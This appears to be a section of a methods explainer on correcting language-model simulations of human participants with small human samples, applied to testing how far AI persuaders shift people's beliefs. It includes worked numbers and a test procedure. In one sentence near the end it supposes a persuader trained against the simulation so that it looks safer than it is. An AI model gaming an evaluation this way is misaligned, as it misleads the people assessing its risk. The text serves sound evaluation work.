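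To estimate a treatment effect, the tester corrects the treatment and control groups separately and subtracts one result from the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software for this. The software can give each group its own weight, which is useful if the simulation predicts one group better than the other. It can also use predictions of how each simulated person would respond in both conditions, which often reduces the random error further. The treatment can make the model play a different kind of person, as Lin and colleagues found, but the comparison with real people includes that error too. This user drift therefore doesn't bias the corrected effect, although it probably lowers the correlation between simulated and real responses, which reduces the gain in precision.

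### Correcting by design or by modelling the error

Design-based supervised learning (Egami et al.) starts from the simulated average and subtracts the error measured in the human sample. With a simple random sample, the result is the full-weight estimate of 3.6.

The method also works when some people are more likely than others to enter the human sample, as long as the tester knows each person's probability of entering. A tester worried about older people could make them twice as likely to enter the sample and then count each one half as much in the error estimate. This requirement is hard to meet because the tester can choose whom to invite but can't control who accepts.

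Plug-in bias correction, which Ludwig and colleagues describe, uses the human sample to predict the simulation's error for each kind of person. Suppose that half of the 200 participants are under 50, and that the simulation exaggerates their belief change by 3 points and the older half's by 7. The average error is 5.0, as before. If 70% of the 10,000 further simulated people are over 50, their average error is 5.8 points, and the corrected estimate is 2.8 instead of 3.6.

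This adjusts for a known difference in age, but it relies on an accurate model of the error. If the error depends on loneliness and the model includes only age, the estimate can be wrong. The tester could also fit a model so detailed that it mostly captures chance differences among the 200 participants.

Prediction-powered inference and plug-in correction both assume that the real and simulated people have the same mix of relevant characteristics, or that the tester has reweighted them to match. The language model must also not have been trained on the responses used for the correction. The tester must write the persona prompts for the counterparts and the further simulated people in the same way, from the same kinds of information. If the counterparts come from two-hour interviews and the other 10,000 from census categories, *C* and *S* may differ because the tester built the two groups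 differently, and the correction will treat that difference as chance variation in who took part.

### How many participants the correction saves

The effective sample size is the number of people that a purely human study would need for the same precision. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, it is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>),

where *n* is the number of human participants.

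| Correlation between people and their counterparts | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 96% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 200 participants therefore give about as precise an estimate as 220 would without simulated people. Increasing the number of simulated people from 10,000 to a million would raise the gain in effective sample size only from 9.7% to 9.9%.

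The formula uses the correlation across individuals, which is much lower than the correlation across the effects of whole experiments. A tester therefore can't use the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found across 70 experiments to justify recruiting a quarter as many people. The digital twins in the Funhouse Mirrors studies correlated at about 0.2 with their human counterparts, which gives a gain of 4%. GPT-4o's predictions of belief change in the PUPPET data had a correlation of 0.46, which would give 27%. But GPT-4o was given each person's real conversation and starting belief, which don't exist for people who are only simulated.

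Measured gains have been similarly modest. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed treating language models' predictions as observations alongside human ones. They added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used 100 human responses to correct simulated answers to each of three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They generated the simulated answers in four ways, with average errors of 35% to 86% of the true value. Correction with the best weight on the simulated answers reduced the average errors to about 3% to 5%. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, equivalent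 to 14 extra people, for the diet question when persona prompts drew on people's earlier answers. The same method gained only 1% on the Supreme Court question and 6.9% on average. Giving the simulated answers full weight made the estimates less precise than the human responses alone, reducing the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average.

Later studies with many more questions found smaller gains from language models. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) applied the correction to Twin-2K-500 and to a large American political survey. The best weight for the simulation was zero for 26 of the 68 questions in Twin-2K-500 and 40 of the 133 in the political survey, so the simulation did not help with about a third of the questions. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested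 83 outcomes from American surveys of health and opinion, and used census data on more than three million people to make further predictions.

| Study and source of the predictions | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues, language models | up to 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, best language-model method | 1% to 14%, average 6.9% |
| Ye and Yoganarasimhan, language models | 3.7% and 1.5% |
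| Wei and Zhu, best language models | 2.6% and 2.8% |
| Wei and Zhu, statistical models trained on survey answers | 6.5% to 12.2% |

None of these studies measured persuasion, so the gain for belief change could be larger or smaller. In Wei and Zhu's study, gains were usually smaller for associations, such as the difference between men and women, than for averages. This is discouraging for testers who want to know which people are most susceptible.

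Ordinary statistical models gained more than language models, but they needed earlier human answers to the same question. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 responses. Language models may therefore be most useful for new questions, which persuasion tests often need.

A tester should still compare the simulation with a simpler alternative. In an experiment, the tester can ask each participant one extra question about their starting belief and adjust for the answer with ordinary regression, which requires no simulated people. The simulation is worth adding only if it makes the estimate more precise than that adjustment does.

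### Spending human participants where they help most

Ye and Yoganarasimhan got more from the simulation by using it to decide how many people should answer each question. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the number of people answering each one should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the correction. Suppose a tester has 200 participants for two topices, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points on both. If the simulated answers have no correlation with people's answers on the first topic and a correlation of 0.6 on the second, the tester should assign 111 people to the first and 89 to the second.

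This allocation, together with the correction, reduced the average squared error by 11.4% in Twin-2K-500 and 10.5% in the political survey. The correction alone reduced it by 3.6% and 1.5%. Ye and Yoganarasimhan used the wording of earlier questions, which both people and a language model had answered, to predict which new questions would be difficult. A bad prediction makes the study less efficient but doesn't bias its results, because people still answer every question.

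This seems a better use of simulation than trying to estimate a single average with slightly fewer human participants. A developer with thirty topics to test could assign most of its human participants to the topics where past simulations have been least informative.

### Where the correction fails

**Small samples.** The tester has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample that is supposed to correct the simulation. Hullman and colleagues describe the well-tuned estimate as at least as precise as the human one, and van Loon and Kanopka write that any positive correlation helps. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that neither claim holds in general for small samples. For normally distributed responses and an unlimited supply of simulated ones, the correction improves precision only if

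*r* > 1/√(*n* − 2).

With 200 people, the correlation has to exceed 0.07, and with 30 people it has to exceed 0.19.

Choosing the weight and calculating the margin of error from the same people can also make the margin too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the sample in half, choosing the weight for each half from the other, and averaging the two estimates. It raises the required correlation to 0.10 for 200 people and 0.28 for 30. A simulation that improves the overall estimate may therefore worsen the estimate for a small subgroup.

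**People unlike the target population.** The correction removes the simulation's error only for the kinds of people in the human sample. In the earlier example, the simulation exaggerated belief change by 3 points for people under 50 and by 7 for older people. If all the human participants had been under 50, the tester would have subtracted only 3 points from 8.6 and reported a change of 5.6 points instead of 3.6. Reweighting by age can't fix this, because the sample has no older people to reweight.

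An accurate average can also hide errors for particular groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women.

The human sample also has to supply the right measurement, such as recorded clicks instead of stated intentions.

**Rare outcomes.** If 1% of people would send money to a scammer, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. With no victims in the sample, the tester can't tell how well the simulation identifies victims, and the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

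A simulation can be good at finding likely victims without improving the estimate much. Suppose it flags 5% of people as likely to pay, and half of all real victims are in that group. The correlation is only 0.21, so the correction increases the effective sample size by 4.5%. The tester could instead raise the flagged group's share of the sample from 5% to about 18% and then reweight the results, which would increase the effective sample size by about 41%. To do this, the tester needs enough information to flag people before recruiting them and enough participants to observe some victims in both groups.

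**A new persuader.** The tester measured an error of 5.0 points with one persuader. Suppose a new version moves simulated people by 12.0 points. Subtracting the old error gives 7.0, but this is justified only if the simulation makes the same average error with the new version. If the extra movement comes entirely from a weakness in the simulation, the new version may still move real people by only 4.0 points. If the new version uses a tactic that works on real people but not on simulated ones, its real effect could be above 7.0.

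Records of past errors can help, but not much. Suppose the tester has measured the error precisely for ten earlier persuaders, and those errors average 5 points with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% range for the new version's real effect is then about 2.3 to 11.7 points. Even that range depends on the new version resembling the earlier ones, which is doubtful if its developers trained it against the simulation.

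### A procedure for a persuasion test

Van Loon and Kanopka recommend running a pilot study, checking how well the predictions match people's responses, and then using the pilot to plan the main study. The version below adds what a persuasion test needs.

1. Define the conclusion and the tolerable error. For example, the tester might want to show that a persuader moves British adults by less than 8 points on average, compared with a neutral conversation, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding this. If the real effect is 5 points and the standard deviation is 20, the study needs about 550 people in each group for an 80% chance of success.

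2. Run a pilot with about 100 people to choose the language model and persona prompt. Don't reduce the main sample because the pilot looks promising. A pilot correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.11 to 0.47, which means a gain of anywhere from 1% to 28%.

3. Fix the analysis before collecting the main data. Record the versions of the persuader and the target model, the persona prompt, the outcome, the subgroups, the rule for choosing the weight and the treatment of simulated conversations that break down. Otherwise a tester could try several prompts and report whichever corrected estimate looks safest.

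4. Draw the human sample at random from the target population, or with known probabilities, and assign people at random to the persuader or the neutral conversation. Leave out the pilot participants, because the tester has already used their answers to choose the simulation. Build the counterparts and the further simulated people from the same kinds of information.

5. Correct each group separately, using cross-fitting to choose the weights. If the best weight is close to zero, report the human result and stop using the simulation for this purpose.

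6. Report the human, simulated and corrected estimates side by side, with their margins of error, the weights and the number of people who dropped out. Suppose both the human and the corrected estimates are 5.2 points and the correlation is 0.3. The upper limit is then 7.2 points without the correction and 7.1 with it. Both are below 8, and readers can see that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the human participants.

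7. Repeat the human study when the persuader changes, and also when the target model, the persona prompt or the population does. A smaller check can show whether the old error estimate still applies. With the same assumptions as before, about 260 new people talking to the new persuader would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the simulation's error. If the new result is anywhere near the threshold, the tester needs the full sample again.
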